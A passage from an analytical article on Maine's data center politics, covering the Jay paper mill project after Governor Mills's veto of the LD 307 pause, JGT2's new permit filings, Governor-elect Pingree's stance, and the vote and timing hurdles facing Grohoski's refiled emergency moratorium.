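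Local bans were also a poor substitute for the pause. The eight towns did not include Jay, Sanford or Brewer, where large projects had some official support or were in planning. A ban in Wells or Peru does not stop a data center elsewhere from raising everyone's electricity prices.

Most of the local bans are short as well. The seven temporary bans approved in November last 180 days, the most Maine law allows without an extension. Counting from the vote, they expire on May 2, 2027. An ordinary state law passed in the 2027 session would probably not take effect until mid-September, so the towns would need to extend their bans to avoid a gap of more than four months.

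### The Jay project after the veto

The project Mills wanted to save stalled seven weeks after the veto. On June 11, Town Manager Shiloh LaFreniere told residents that Sentinel had notified JGT2 "of their intent not to move forward at this point", according to Connecticut Public's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill* (2026). JGT2 was talking to other interested companies. The partners had tentatively planned to break ground in July, the Portland Press Herald reported.

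Sachs said the benefits had seemed "overstated at best", according to Maine Morning Star's *Jay data center on hold indefinitely as company backs out* (2026). Sentinel's departure shows that the contract Mills cited in her letter was less secure than it sounded. It doesn't show whether the benefits were overstated, because a company can leave a project whose job estimates were accurate.

The headline of *SHUTDOWN 2.0*, an article by Bruns in a trade publication for companies choosing business locations, blamed "data center resistance" for the stalled project. This is plausible because the veto blocked the pause but gave investors little assurance about 2027. Mills was due to leave office that January, and all three candidates to replace her later said they would have signed LD 307. Sentinel had planned to open in early 2028, so another pause could have begun before it finished building.

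#### New permit applications

JGT2 renewed its plan for an AI data center on November 9 by filing permit applications, according to *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill* (Valigra, 2026). It applied to the DEP for an amended site location permit and an air emissions license, according to the *Sentinel* page in Baxtel, an industry directory.

The filings lend some support to what Sachs told the House in April. A request to amend a site permit suggests JGT2 already had one for a different plan. The new air license application suggests the project still lacked at least one important approval when Mills wrote that it had received several.

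It is unclear who would run the data center. A November headline on Baxtel says JGT2 revived the plan "With Sentinel", but the same page still lists the project as withdrawn and says Sentinel dropped it. JGT2 plans to answer questions at an open house on December 10, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay Select Board updated on plans for three large-scale projects*.

#### Pingree's position

Governor-elect Hannah Pingree, a Democrat, responded the day after the filing that Jay should not be a data center "testing ground", Valigra reported. She has also said she would sign a ban, according to The Maine Monitor.

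Pingree's comment reverses the governor's office's position on the issue that decided LD 307. Mills thought Jay's needs justified letting the project go first. Pingree's comment implies that Maine should not learn what a large data center does by building one in a town in Jay's position.

Her comment does not stop the applications, because the DEP has to judge them under the law in force, and a governor's opposition is not one of the permit criteria. Pingree takes office in early January 2027 and would need a new law to halt the project outright.

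### The refiled pause

Butts reported that Grohoski announced her refiled bill for a pause on November 12. The new bill keeps LD 307's end date of November 1, 2027, drops the Coordination Council and adds an emergency preamble.

Sophie Warren, who moved from the House to the Senate in the November election, has submitted a companion bill based on the Advisory Council's main recommendations. She wants it to protect ratepayers, water and land and to make data centers provide good jobs and community benefits.

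The two bills depend on each other. Warren's rules would do little about projects permitted before the rules take effect, and if the Legislature passed no rules, Grohoski's pause would only delay those projects. Sarah Woodbury of Maine Conservation Voters endorsed the pause for this reason, saying it would spare the state from "scrambling after the fact".

#### How much time it could cover

Because Grohoski kept the old end date, every week of debate shortens the pause.

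| When the pause takes effect | Days until November 1, 2027 |
|---|---|
| July 29, 2026 (LD 307, if Mills had signed it) | 460 |
| January 29, 2027, when the Advisory Council's report is due | 276 |
| March 31, 2027 | 215 |
| June 16, 2027, the scheduled end of the session | 138 |
| September 14, 2027, as an ordinary law | 48 |

Even if lawmakers passed the bill quickly in January, the new pause would last only about nine months. Without the emergency preamble, it would last less than seven weeks and start at about the same time as any new rules passed in that session, so it would serve almost no purpose. Lawmakers could choose a later end date, but the bill as announced would have to take effect early to be of much use.

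#### The votes it needs

The new pause is an emergency bill, so it needs 101 votes in the House and 24 in the Senate, no matter how many members are absent. That makes it harder to pass than a veto override, which counts only the members who vote. LD 307 would not have met the emergency requirement. The most votes it ever got were 83 in the House, 18 too few, and 21 in the Senate, three too few.

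Democrats won larger majorities in November, and Grohoski said she was confident of passing a moratorium "with united, bipartisan support". She will need Republican votes unless Democrats hold two-thirds of each chamber (101 House seats and 24 Senate seats) and all vote together. Pingree's support removes the threat of a veto, but the two-thirds requirement still applies.

The emergency preamble also creates a legal risk. Maine's constitution says an emergency law may not infringe municipalities' right of home rule, and this one would stop towns from approving projects they want. The state could reply that home rule covers local matters and that a large data center affects the whole grid. Opponents would still have an argument they could not have made against LD 307, which was an ordinary bill.

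#### Whether it would stop the Jay project

The new pause might come too late for Jay even if it passes. LD 307's language did not clearly cover applications already under review. JGT2 filed its applications in November, so the DEP could begin judging them on their merits before an emergency law takes effect. JGT2 could then argue that the old law protected them.

Grohoski could reduce that risk by adding a sentence expressly covering pending applications, as the 2021 ballot measure on the transmission line did. That would make the bill more clearly aimed at one project, and it could lose her votes among members who sympathize with Jay. It also might not help if the DEP issued the permits first and JGT2 spent heavily on construction relying on them.

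The new Legislature took office on December 2, 2026, and normally begins most of its work on bills in January. An emergency pause could therefore realistically take effect no sooner than about two months after JGT2 filed its applications.
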